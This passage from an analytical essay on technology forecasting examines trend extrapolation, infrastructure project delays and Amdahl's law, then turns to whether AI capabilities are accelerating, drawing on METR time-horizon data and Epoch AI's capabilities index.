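The same issue arises when a forecaster extrapolates an input and expects the output to keep pace. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that computing resources doubled about every two years, while the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents doubled only about every ten. They explain the gap with a standard economic formula in which output is proportional to K^0.2 · L^0.8, where K is computing resources and L is the number of researchers. They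 chose the exponent 0.8 because about 80% of the value that research organisations add goes to staff pay. Doubling computing resources then raises output by only 15%, so it takes five doublings, or ten years, to double output.

Paper counts are a crude measure of progress. Douglas and Verstyuk estimated doubling times of only 2.5 to 3 years from AI test scores, probably in part because their formula assumes AI receives a constant share of the world's computing, although its share has recently risen. Harris cites more specific results from Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

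### Trends that continued and trends that stopped

Forecasters who expected solar power to level off have been wrong for many years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a well-known chart of projections from the International Energy Agency's (IEA) yearly *World Energy Outlook*. In edition after edition, the IEA projected that the solar capacity added each year would flatten out at about its current level, and each time it kept growing. The IEA says that its scenarios work out the consequences of given policies and aren't forecasts, but many readers used them as forecasts.

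But extending the exponential didn't work for solar deployment either. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond compared two projections. An IEA scenario favourable to renewables had solar panels generating 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, while a plain extrapolation had solar power supplying 20% of all energy by 2027. In 2024 solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity and a much smaller share of its energy. It now looks likely to reach the IEA's 16% around 2030, some twenty years early, while the extrapolation will prove far too high. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production departs from an exponential trend more readily than cost does.

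Some of the pessimism about new technologies may come from a statistical error. Wagenvoort's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), shows that the usual ways of fitting an S-curve to early data underestimate the ceiling on average. The bias can persist even when 30% of the curve is visible. After correcting for it, he finds that the data for solar panels and electric cars point to continued growth.

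The airspeed record rose for decades as jet engines replaced propellers and designers improved each kind of engine, but then the trend stopped. In 1976 an American SR-71 reconnaissance plane flew at about 3,500 km/h, a record that has stood for fifty years. Higher speeds were physically possible, since the rocket-powered X-15 had flown about twice as fast in 1967 after a larger aircraft released it in midair. Astral Codex Ten attributes the end of the trend to the limits of the last type of engine and a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop a better one.

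Processor clock speeds also stopped rising exponentially, although the industry wanted the trend to continue. A chip's clock speed is the number of basic steps it takes per second. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 0.74 megahertz in 1971, and its fastest desktop chip in 2004 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, about 5,000 times as fast, which is a doubling every 2.7 years. On the same trend, desktop chips would have passed 600 gigahertz by 2024, but the fastest reached about 6 gigahertz, and only in short bursts.

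Clock speeds stalled because of heat. For decades engineers had lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, so that a faster chip didn't run much hotter. In the early 2000s they could no longer lower the voltage enough, because very small transistors leak current even when they are switched off. Manufacturers kept doubling the number of transistors, but used the extra ones to put several processors on one chip. A forecast made in 2004 by extending past trends would therefore have been right about transistor counts and badly wrong about clock speeds. The stall also mattered for practical uses, since programs written to do one step at a time gained little from more processors.

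Experts have also been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades, expert forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three. Costs had generally been rising, so even a simple extrapolation would have been more accurate.

### The scores of futurists' predictions

Futurists often use trends to predict how people will live, which is much harder than predicting a price. Kurzweil is a good test case because he published long lists of dated predictions. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded 147 predictions he had made for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups add up to 86%, the success rate his supporters often quote.

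Outside graders have given Kurzweil's predictions much lower scores. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them. Fewer than half of the ratings were "true" or "weakly true". He later repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019, and the volunteers judged more than half of them false. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), gives Kurzweil a score of 7%.

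Much of the disagreement over Kurzweil's predictions comes from their loose wording. He predicted that by 2009 computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. A lenient grader could count music players clipped to a shirt, while a strict one could object that hardly anyone wore a computer in a ring or an earring. He also predicted that a $1,000 personal computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second. Graphics cards costing a few hundred dollars had reached that speed by 2008, but the main processors in ordinary computers were still more than ten times slower.

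The graders also made different choices about what to count. A sentence with three claims can be graded as one partially correct prediction, or as two correct predictions and one wrong one. Kurzweil's "essentially correct" predictions came true a year or two late, so a grader who is strict about dates would mark them wrong. The predictions for 2019 were more ambitious than those for 2009, so a grader who includes more of them will give a lower score.

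These percentages don't measure skill well, because a forecaster can score highly by predicting what everyone already expects. A fair test would compare Kurzweil's predictions with what other informed people thought likely in 1999, and none of the three gradings does this.

Kurzweil was roughly right about the price of computing, which he could extrapolate from a long record. But he also predicted that in 2009 people would create most text by dictating to a computer, which was clearly wrong. Computers had become fast enough for speech recognition by then, but the software still made too many mistakes, and most people in offices preferred to type.

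Luu also graded other well-known futurists, and most of them scored badly too. Some people who had written about their own industries did much better. In his view, the futurists with poor records often assumed that exponential progress in one area would solve problems in many others. The people with good records knew their subjects in detail, including why something might not happen.

### When extrapolation has worked

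Extrapolation works best when the thing being measured stays the same. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is as useful now as it was in 1960, so its prices can be compared across the whole record. Television sets have improved a lot, and Farmer and Lafond give them as an example of a technology whose price per unit leaves out much of the progress.

Extrapolating exponential trends also works better with a long record. When Farmer and Lafond increased the number of yearly changes used for each forecast from 4 to 16, the errors kept falling. This suggests that most technologies in their sample improved at fairly stable rates. If the rates had changed often, adding older data would have increased the errors.

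A trend also continues only while someone has a reason to pay for the next improvement. Each fall in the price of solar panels brought in new buyers, whose money paid for more factories and research. Very few customers would have paid for an aircraft faster than the SR-71. To judge whether a trend will last, a forecaster therefore needs to know who is paying for the improvements, what they get in return, and how close the technology is to a physical limit.

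When a technology does catch on, its spread is fairly predictable. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) studied 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their S-curves had very similar shapes. Its central forecasts, based on that common shape, were typically within a factor of two of the actual outcome, even when made decades ahead for technologies at only 5% of their final level. However, the sample contains only technologies that completed their rise, and an early observer can't be sure that a new product will do the same. *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (Tankwa, 2026) similarly warns that careless use of S-curves can make a contested and uncertain process look inevitable.

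A factor-of-two error moves the predicted date by one doubling or halving time, which is two years for transistor counts and about seven years for the price of solar modules. Uncertainty about the level that a milestone requires has the same effect. If a job turns out to require ten times the level that the forecaster assumed, the milestone arrives 3.3 doubling times later, even if the trend continues as predicted.

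## Did large infrastructure projects get faster as technology improved?

Better tools should help projects finish sooner. Large construction projects are a good test of this because their planned and actual opening dates are public, and machines for drilling and digging are far better than they were in 1870. The result matters for the fourth premise of an argument from acceleration, which is that nothing slower than the trend determines when a milestone is reached.

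The table below compares older projects with newer ones of a similar kind. The planned date is the one in effect around the time work began, except for California, where it comes from the plan in place when voters approved the project in 2008. For the reactors, work begins when the first concrete is poured.

| Project | Size | Work began | Planned opening | Opened, or latest date | Years of work |
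|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First US transcontinental railway | 2,860 km | 1863 | by 1876 | 1869 | 6 |
| California high-speed rail | 794 km | 2015 | 2020 | first section 2033 | 18 or more |
| Gotthard rail tunnel | 15 km | 1872 | 1880 | 1882 | 9 |
| Gotthard Base Tunnel | 57 km | 1999 | 2012 | 2016 | 17 |
| Panama Canal, American phase | 80 km | 1904 | 1915 | 1914 | 10 |
| Panama Canal expansion | third lane of locks | 2007 | 2014 | 2016 | 9 |
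| Dungeness B nuclear station, UK | 2 reactors | 1965 | 1970 | 1983 | 18 |
| Vogtle 3, US | 1 reactor | 2013 | 2016 | 2023 | 10 |
| Hinkley Point C, UK | 2 reactors | 2017 | 2025 | 2030 | 13 |

The two railways differ most. The Central Pacific and Union Pacific companies built about 450 km of line a year and finished seven years before Congress's deadline. Congress gave them land and loans for every mile, so they built quickly and often badly, and later had to rebuild much of the track. La Opinión's *¿Cuándo estará listo el tren bala de California?* (2026) reports that builders in California had completed 128 km of guideway, the structure that carries the track, by early 2026. That is less than 12 km a year since groundbreaking in 2015. The state is now concentrating on a 275 km section between Merced and Bakersfield, and OKDIARIO's *California's bullet train is no longer the project voters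 approved in 2008* gives 2033 as the target for the first trains there. A line for trains at over 300 km/h needs gentler curves and a bridge at every road, so each kilometre takes much more work than a kilometre of track across Nebraska did in 1867.

The Panama Canal's expansion took about as long as the American work on the original canal, although it was a much smaller job. The United States finished the canal in ten years, after a French company had spent eight years on it and gone bankrupt. The expansion added a third lane of locks and new approach channels, and took nearly nine years.

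The delays at Hinkley Point began before construction. In 2007 the head of EDF Energy promised that the company's first British nuclear plant would be running "before Christmas 2017" (Watts, *Hinkley Point C Is Late*, 2026), but EDF didn't pour the first concrete until that year. When it made its final decision to build, in 2016, it expected to finish in 2025. The first reactor is now due in 2030 (Holder, *Hinkley Point C*). Infobae's *EDF ganó un 26,6% menos en 2025* (2026) puts the cost at £35 billion in 2015 prices, nearly double the original figure. Long delays in nuclear construction aren't new, though, since Dungeness B, started in 1965, took even longer.

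### Output per year and time to completion

Louis Favre, the Geneva engineer who won the contract for the first Gotthard tunnel, had a strong financial incentive to finish quickly. He had eight years to build it, according to *Gotthard*, a history by the Swiss construction company Implenia. He would earn 5,000 francs for each day he finished early and lose 5,000 for each day he was late, with the penalty rising to 10,000 from the seventh month. Favre died in 1879, before the two ends of the tunnel met. The tunnel was 15 months late, and the delay ruined his company.

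Favre's crews were still fast by the standards of the time. According to an 1880 newspaper article, *Completion of Mount St. Gothard Tunnel*, they bored the tunnel, relative to its length, in less than half the time of the Mont Cenis tunnel and a quarter of the time of the Hauenstein tunnel. Builders had finished both within the previous 25 years. Favre used compressed-air drills and dynamite, then a recent invention, so better tools probably did speed up tunnelling in those decades.

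The Gotthard Base Tunnel runs through the same mountains, about 600 metres lower. AlpTransit Gotthard's *Chronology of a Project of the Century* (2018), the builder's record, dates the official start to November 1999 and the end of boring to March 2011. In that time crews cut about 153 km of tunnels, shafts and passages, or 13.5 km a year. Favre's crews had cut 15 km in about seven and a half years, or 2 km a year.

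Part of this increase came from working on five sections at once instead of from two ends, but the machines were also faster. One took just under four years to bore 15 km from Bodio to Faido, averaging about 11 metres a day, while Favre's crews averaged less than 3 metres a day at each end. The real gain is even larger, because Favre's crews were advancing a small pilot tunnel that they still had to widen. On the best day, a machine advanced 56 metres, according to ENR's *Gotthard Tunnel, World Record in Alps, Completes After Nearly Two Decades*.

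Output per year therefore rose nearly sevenfold, while the time from the start of work to regular trains went from 9 years to 17. The Swiss used the faster machines to build a more ambitious route, which was flat, almost four times as long, and had a separate tube for each direction. They also made the work much safer, with nine workers dying during construction of the Base Tunnel, compared with around 200 for the first tunnel.

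In any industry, output can rise without completion times falling. Suppose a shipyard builds ten ships side by side and each takes two years, so that it launches five a year on average. If the yard doubles its number of berths, a chart of its output will show a rise to ten ships a year, but each customer will still wait two years.

### Were the durations fixed?

Several tunnels through the Alps are close to 15 km long, which makes them easier to compare than most projects.

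| Tunnel | Length | Work and opening | Years | Km per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gotthard rail | 15.0 km | 1872–1882 | 9 | 1.6 |
| Lötschberg rail | 14.6 km | 1907–1913 | 6 | 2.3 |
| Gotthard road | 16.9 km | 1970–1980 | 10 | 1.6 |
| Ceneri Base (rail, two tubes) | 15.4 km | 2006–2020 | 14 | 1.1 |
| Gotthard road, second tube | 16.9 km | 2021–2030 (planned) | 9 | 1.9 |

The five tunnels in this table are about the same length, but their construction times vary by more than a factor of two, with no clear trend in either direction. The three Gotthard tunnels each took about a decade, even though their builders had different tools. The Lötschberg Tunnel, which opened in 1913, took six years, and the Ceneri tunnel took fourteen. The longer Lötschberg Base Tunnel, at 34.6 km, took only about eight years from 1999, half as long as the Gotthard Base Tunnel.

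American nuclear plants began taking longer to build. Point Beach 1 in Wisconsin, started in 1967, took less than three and a half years. Vogtle 1 in Georgia, started in 1976, took almost eleven. Vogtle 3, started at the same site nearly four decades later, took more than ten. Construction had therefore slowed by the 1980s, and better technology didn't reverse that.

Other countries built quickly with the same generation of technology. In Japan, the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 reactor went from first concrete to commercial operation in four years in the 1990s. China started building the 1,318 km high-speed line from Beijing to Shanghai in April 2008, seven months before California's vote, and opened it in June 2011. It built over 400 km a year, close to the pace of the American transcontinental railway. A slow project in one country may therefore reflect how that country chooses routes, pays contractors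 and settles objections, rather than what the technology requires.

### How far projects miss their plans

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, has collected much of the evidence on how they turn out. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), which he wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner, uses a database of more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries. It compares each project's final cost, adjusted for inflation, with the estimate when the decision to build was made. Only 8.5% of the projects met both their cost and time targets.

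| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Share with an overrun above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | 37% |
| Information technology | 73% | 18% |
| Rail | 39% | 28% |
| Tunnels | 37% | 28% |
| Roads | 16% | 11% |
| Wind power | 13% | 7% |
| Solar power | 1% | 2% |

These figures measure cost, but forecasting dates requires figures on delays. The two tend to go together, since a late project has to pay its staff and lenders for longer. *Should We Build More Large Dams?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2014) studied 245 large dams from 1934 to 2007 and found that the work took 44% longer than planned on average. At that rate, a dam planned to take seven years would take about ten. The estimates did not become more accurate over those seven decades, although engineers gained computers and far better surveys.

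A schedule overrun measures a project's duration against its plan, so overruns alone can't show whether projects have become faster or slower. If planners promise five years where their predecessors promised ten, overruns will grow even if projects take just as long as before.

The size of the overrun also depends on which estimate the researcher starts from. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018), object that Flyvbjerg's earlier work on transport compares the final cost with an estimate made before engineers had worked out the design, so some of the increase comes from changes in what the client ordered. This is a reasonable criticism of calling the overruns mistakes or lies. It matters less to someone forecasting an opening date, who usually hears an early estimate and wants to know what tends to happen next. A more important limitation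 for forecasting is that the database contains only projects for which someone kept and released usable records, so it isn't a random sample.

Construction as a whole has not become more productive in the United States. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson report in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (2023) that value added per construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Part of this decline may appear only because official price indexes miss improvements in quality, so they also measured the number of homes built per worker, which had stagnated or fallen too. They also found that builders had become worse at turning materials into finished buildings.

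This decline is in output per worker, which differs from a project's pace and its duration. A builder with less productive workers can keep to the same schedule by hiring more of them. The national figures also largely cover houses, offices and roads, and productivity clearly rose in some specialised work, such as boring through hard rock.

### Why faster tools save so little time

In a large project, some steps can't start until others finish. The longest chain of such steps is the critical path, and it sets the shortest time the project can take. Speeding up a step outside the critical path doesn't finish the project any sooner. At the Gotthard Base Tunnel, crews between Amsteg and Sedrun broke through in October 2007, nine months earlier than planned, but the tunnel couldn't open before other crews cut through the last rock between Sedrun and Faido, which they did in March 2011.

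Even then, regular service was more than five and a half years away, whereas the first tunnel had opened 22 months after its crews met in the middle. Workers had to finish laying track and installing power, signalling and safety systems, then test them. According to Rhine-Alpine Corridor's *Excellent construction works speed up the completion of Gotthard Base Tunnel*, faster construction allowed an earlier handover, but the time for testing, trial operation and authorisation remained the same. The trade journal *tunnel* (2011) had reported that trial running before approval would take at least six months, judging by experience with the Lötschberg Base Tunnel. The builders handed over the tunnel on 1 June 2016, and regular trains started just over six months later, on 11 December.

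In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl made a similar argument about adding processors to a computer. Engineers now express it as a formula, Amdahl's law. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a better tool makes a share p of it faster by a factor of s. The unaffected part still takes 1 − p, and the improved part takes p/s, so the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

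If a tool makes 30% of a project ten times faster, p is 0.3 and s is 10. The speed-up is 1 / (0.7 + 0.03), or 1.37, so a ten-year project takes 7.3 years. A second tenfold improvement in the tool cuts that to 7.03 years, and a third cuts it to 7.003. The tool improves exponentially throughout, but the project's duration hardly changes after the first step. If new safety tests or permits added 2.7 years, the project would take ten years again.

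The Base Tunnel's own dates give a more realistic example. It took 24.2 years to get from the referendum that approved the tunnel in September 1992 to regular service in December 2016. Boring, including the access tunnels, took 11.4 of those years, or 47%. If crews had bored ten times as fast and everything else had taken the same time, the tunnel would have opened after about 14 years, or 1.73 times as fast. Even if boring had taken no time, the project would have taken almost 13 years.

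Amdahl's law assumes that the steps happen one after another. When steps overlap, the saving can be even smaller. If boring a tunnel takes six years while another team spends five years building the approach line, a machine that bores ten times faster saves only one year, because the approach line still takes five. Crews installed some of the Base Tunnel's railway equipment while others were still boring elsewhere, so the figures above probably overstate the time that faster boring would have saved.

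Much of the wait in Switzerland was for decisions and money. Engineers presented a construction design for a Gotthard base tunnel in 1975, but in 1983 the government concluded that a new line through the Alps was "not urgent". The vote came 17 years after the design, and construction later took another 17 years. A legal dispute over the contract to fit out the finished Ceneri tunnel delayed its opening from 2019 to 2020, according to ENR.

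Many steps in California's high-speed rail schedule depend on legal and political decisions. The state's rail authority wants to move the Merced station about four miles out of town, which it says would save roughly $1 billion. The legislature would first have to change a law that gives priority to a line from downtown Merced (The Merced FOCUS, *California High-Speed Rail board approves business plan*, 2026). Most of the bills that the authority considered necessary for its current schedule failed in 2026 (CalMatters, *California high-speed rail fails to accomplish most of its legislative goals*, 2026). The authority's board approved the environmental documents for the final segment, which would reach Anaheim, only in late October 2026, 18 years after the vote (Welk, *Special Report*, 2026). The US Council on Environmental Quality found in 2020 that federal agencies nationwide had taken an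 average of four and a half years to complete an environmental impact statement.

Nuclear builders also have a problem with one-off designs. Hinkley Point C uses a French reactor design, but EDF says that British rules forced it to make about 7,000 changes, so its crews were in many ways building a new type of plant. Repetition seems to help, since EDF reports that work on the second Hinkley reactor is going 20 to 30% faster than the same work on the first. The next British station, Sizewell C, will reuse 85% of the Hinkley design. In *Sizewell C* (2026), the Public Accounts Committee, a group of British members of parliament, doubts that this will be enough. It notes that no comparable station has been finished on time and on budget, and that projects with this reactor design have run up to 14 years late. The official estimate for finishing Sizewell C is between 2039 and 2043.

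### When better tools did shorten the work

The Human Genome Project, which set out to sequence human DNA, is a favourite example of Kurzweil's. It began in 1990, and its planners allowed 15 years. By late 1998, the laboratories had finished about 6% of the sequence. At that average rate, the work would have taken until the 2120s. Instead, the project announced its completion in April 2003, two years early. Going from 6% to 100% takes about four doublings, so the finished share had doubled roughly every 13 months.

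Better tools could have such a large effect because most of the work left by 1998 was sequencing, which laboratories could divide into millions of similar pieces and run on many machines at once. Researchers had already spent much of the early period mapping the chromosomes and improving their methods. If sequencing made up 95% of the remaining time, making it ten times faster would speed up the remaining work by a factor of 6.9, compared with 1.37 if it made up 30%.

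The Human Genome Project is still weaker support for forecasting from acceleration than it first appears. Its planners chose 2005 rather than a much later date because they expected methods to improve, and the project took 13 years instead of the planned 15. It also left out about 8% of the genome, which consisted of highly repetitive stretches that the machines of 2003 couldn't put in order. Researchers published a complete sequence only in 2022. Extending the curve from 1998 would have been right about most of the genome but almost two decades too early for the rest.

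Solar farms have the lowest average cost overrun in Flyvbjerg's table, at 1%. A solar farm is made of thousands of copies of the same few parts. Crews learn from the first rows, several crews can work at the same time, and a finished section can start generating before the others are ready, whereas a tunnel can't carry trains until its whole length is finished.

The solar industry as a whole has also grown very quickly. *The Economist* calculated in 2024 that the world took a year to install a gigawatt of solar panels in 2004, a month in 2010, a week in 2016 and, at times, a single day in 2023. These figures again measure annual output, and individual solar farms have not become hundreds of times faster to build. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical US power project completed in 2023 (most were solar, wind or batteries) took nearly five years from requesting a grid connection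 to starting operation, up from less than two years in 2008.

American shipyards increased output and shortened completion times during the Second World War. The first Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, took about eight months to build. Within a few years, the average was around six weeks. The yards built more than 2,700 ships to essentially the same design and welded large sections together before moving them to the slip, and the government bought every ship they could finish.

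Governments can also shorten the critical path. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days. But the British regulator did not authorise the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, until December. Almost all of those eleven months went into testing and production, so a faster design method would have saved a few days at most. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. Companies beat it mainly by overlapping steps that are normally done one after another. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and infections were so common that the trials produced results quickly.

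The best-known crash programmes are a biased sample, though, because people remember the ones that succeeded. In 1971 President Richard Nixon called for an effort against cancer like the ones that had split the atom and put people on the moon. More than fifty years later there is no general cure. Money and urgency can remove waiting time between known steps, but nobody in 1971 knew what steps would lead to a cure.

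### Is infrastructure a good comparison for software?

In the fast projects, most of the remaining work was repeating a task that people already knew how to do, and they could do many copies at once. Either the faster tool applied to that task, or someone removed the delays around it. At the Gotthard, in California and at Hinkley Point, much of the time went into steps that had to happen in order, often only once, and that required permission.

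By these criteria, infrastructure is a poor reference class for much of software. A software company doesn't need to buy land along a route, and it can copy a finished program for almost nothing. Its developers can also release an early version, see what goes wrong and correct it the same week, whereas a partly built reactor can't be used. The record of tunnels and power stations therefore gives little reason to expect a better AI model to take a decade to build. It applies more directly to the physical side of AI, such as data centres and their power supply.

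Large organisations often struggle to install software. Information technology projects in Flyvbjerg's database cost 73% more than planned on average, about twice the overrun for tunnels. Most stay below that average, but the 18% with overruns above 50% cost more than five times their budgets on average. These projects often require an organisation to replace a system it can't switch off, move its records and retrain its staff. Installing an AI system in a bank or a hospital may be more like these projects than like releasing a new model.

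*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay by the research organisation Epoch AI, warns against "reference class tennis", in which people answer each comparison with another. Someone who expects rapid change can cite the genome or fruit flies, whose populations double in days, while a sceptic can cite Hinkley Point. The essay suggests choosing a specific technology, stating what AI workers could do, and estimating how long they would need to develop it. It cites Damon Binder's calculation that an economy with abundant robot labour could double a simple solar power system within weeks. The calculation doesn't address when such robots will exist or whether anyone would let them build that fast, but it suggests that today's construction times are far from a physical limit.

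Amdahl's law can help a forecaster choose a comparison, provided they estimate p, the share of the job that the technology speeds up. That share can change, because a tool that drafts environmental documents speeds up a step that boring machines did not. For the hospital's translation program, suppose it takes two years to put a new version into use, and programming accounts for three months of that. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the total falls to about 21 months. If AI also halves the time for testing, approval and staff training, it falls to about 11 months.

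## Is AI progress itself speeding up?

Kurzweil could show that computing had accelerated because he tracked one quantity, speed per dollar, over most of a century. AI researchers had no such quantity until recently. They usually test AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Epoch AI points out that a benchmark can't distinguish a model from a much better one if both score 0% or both score 100%. Models now move between those two scores so quickly that no single benchmark can show a long trend.

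METR and Epoch AI have each built a longer record by putting the results of many tests on one scale. METR's scale is the time people need to do the same tasks, while Epoch's is an index without units.

### From test results to a doubling time

METR needed some tasks easy enough for the models of 2019 and others hard enough for today's. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR's original 2025 collection combined three sets of tasks. One consists of 66 small steps that each take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, and another contains research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. In January 2026, METR enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

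Next, METR works out how long each task takes a person. It times software engineers attempting the task, typically about four times per task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR couldn't get valid times this way and used an expert's figure instead.

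AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. How long the AI takes doesn't matter. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. The curve gives the probability of success, p, on a task that takes a person t minutes:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log2(t)

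The number α is higher for a more capable model, and β describes how fast its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is the t for which log2(t) = α/β.

If a model has an α of 3.6 and a β of 0.6, then α/β is 6 and its 50% time horizon is 2^6, or 64 minutes. On the same curve, it has a 77% chance of completing a 16-minute task and a 23% chance of completing one of just over four hours. Its 80% time horizon is 13 minutes.

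Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. The slope is the number of doublings per year. Nguyen and Fithian stress that METR doesn't use release dates until this last step, so the method doesn't build exponential growth into the time horizons. They don't dispute that the growth is exponential.

A model with a 12-hour time horizon can't necessarily do half of an engineer's 12-hour jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and ordinary work: a program can score every task, no task involves working with other agents, and few tasks punish mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. Errors in those times affect the length of the time horizons more than their trend. If every human time were twice too long, every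 time horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would be wrong only if the percentage error varied with task length, which is possible because METR more often has to estimate the times of long tasks.

### What happened to the doubling time

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's values for several well-known models. The last column of this table gives the doubling time those values imply.

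| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

These figures look superexponential, but the last one is very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. A time horizon of 5 hours would imply a doubling time of 8 months since GPT-5, while 66 hours would imply 1.3 months. The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, which left METR with too few failures to locate the limit of its ability. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artifact.

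A trend fitted to many models is more reliable than a comparison of two. In the January 2026 analysis, the time horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. The doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic study of AI research, gives 95% intervals of 162 to 223 days for the full period and 107 to 161 days since 2023. These intervals don't overlap, so progress almost certainly sped up at some point.

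The sequence 196, 131, 89 suggests that the doubling time keeps falling, but a single drop would produce a similar sequence, because all three periods end at the same time and each later start leaves out more of the slow early years. Suppose the doubling time was 7 months from 2019 through 2023 and 4 months in 2024 and 2025. The average would be 5.8 months measured from 2019, 4.7 months from 2023 and 4.0 months from 2024.

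We need a later period to tell whether the doubling time dropped once or is still falling. On 20 November 2026, METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months (roughly 110 days). This falls between the January figures for models since 2023 and since 2024. If the doubling time had been 89 days in January and had then shrunk by Lifland and Jurkovic's 10% per doubling, it would have been under two months by November. The comparison is imperfect, because METR changed the tasks and a trend fitted over several doublings lags behind a recent change. Still, the update doesn't show the decline that a 10% rule would predict.

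A steady trend can also beat expectations. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged this forecast much too conservative. She had started from the long-run doubling time, which implied slightly less than 20 hours, and added only a little in case the faster recent pace was real. She would have come closer by assuming a constant doubling time of four months.

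The November update also added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The rapid doubling therefore describes work whose answers a program can check. Companies' own records also suggest that models are less capable on real work than on these tests. *Research acceleration* reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap between tests and real work is widening.

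### A steady index and short-lived benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, using the scores that together best fit the actual results. It can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks. The index covers more than software, but a point on it has no everyday meaning.

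The ECI also shows one clear acceleration. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, which is about 90% faster. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to September 2026, put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. The differences between these recent rates are too small to establish a second acceleration.

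This agrees fairly well with METR's record. If the time horizon doubles every four months while the ECI rises by 15 points a year, each doubling corresponds to 5 points. A steady rise in the ECI then means a constant doubling time, so we can describe the same progress as linear in the ECI or exponential in the time horizon, as Ord did with chess ratings. By either measure, progress sped up in 2024 and has been roughly steady since.

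Epoch AI's article on whether AI capabilities have accelerated found that they had on three measures, mainly covering programming and mathematics. AI companies have worked hard on both fields, partly because a computer can check the answers. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no such speed-up when the models had no external tools. But Epoch had only about a year of results from before the speed-up seen on the other measures, so it could easily have missed an acceleration on this one.

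Many people get their impression of acceleration from benchmarks that were meant to stay difficult for years. The table shows three recent ones. FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics problems, ARC-AGI-2 contains visual puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 contains small games whose rules the player has to discover.

| Benchmark | Released | Best AI score at release | Later score | Time between |
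|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 5% | 84.6%, February 2026 | 11 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 62.7%, September 2026 | just over 5 months |

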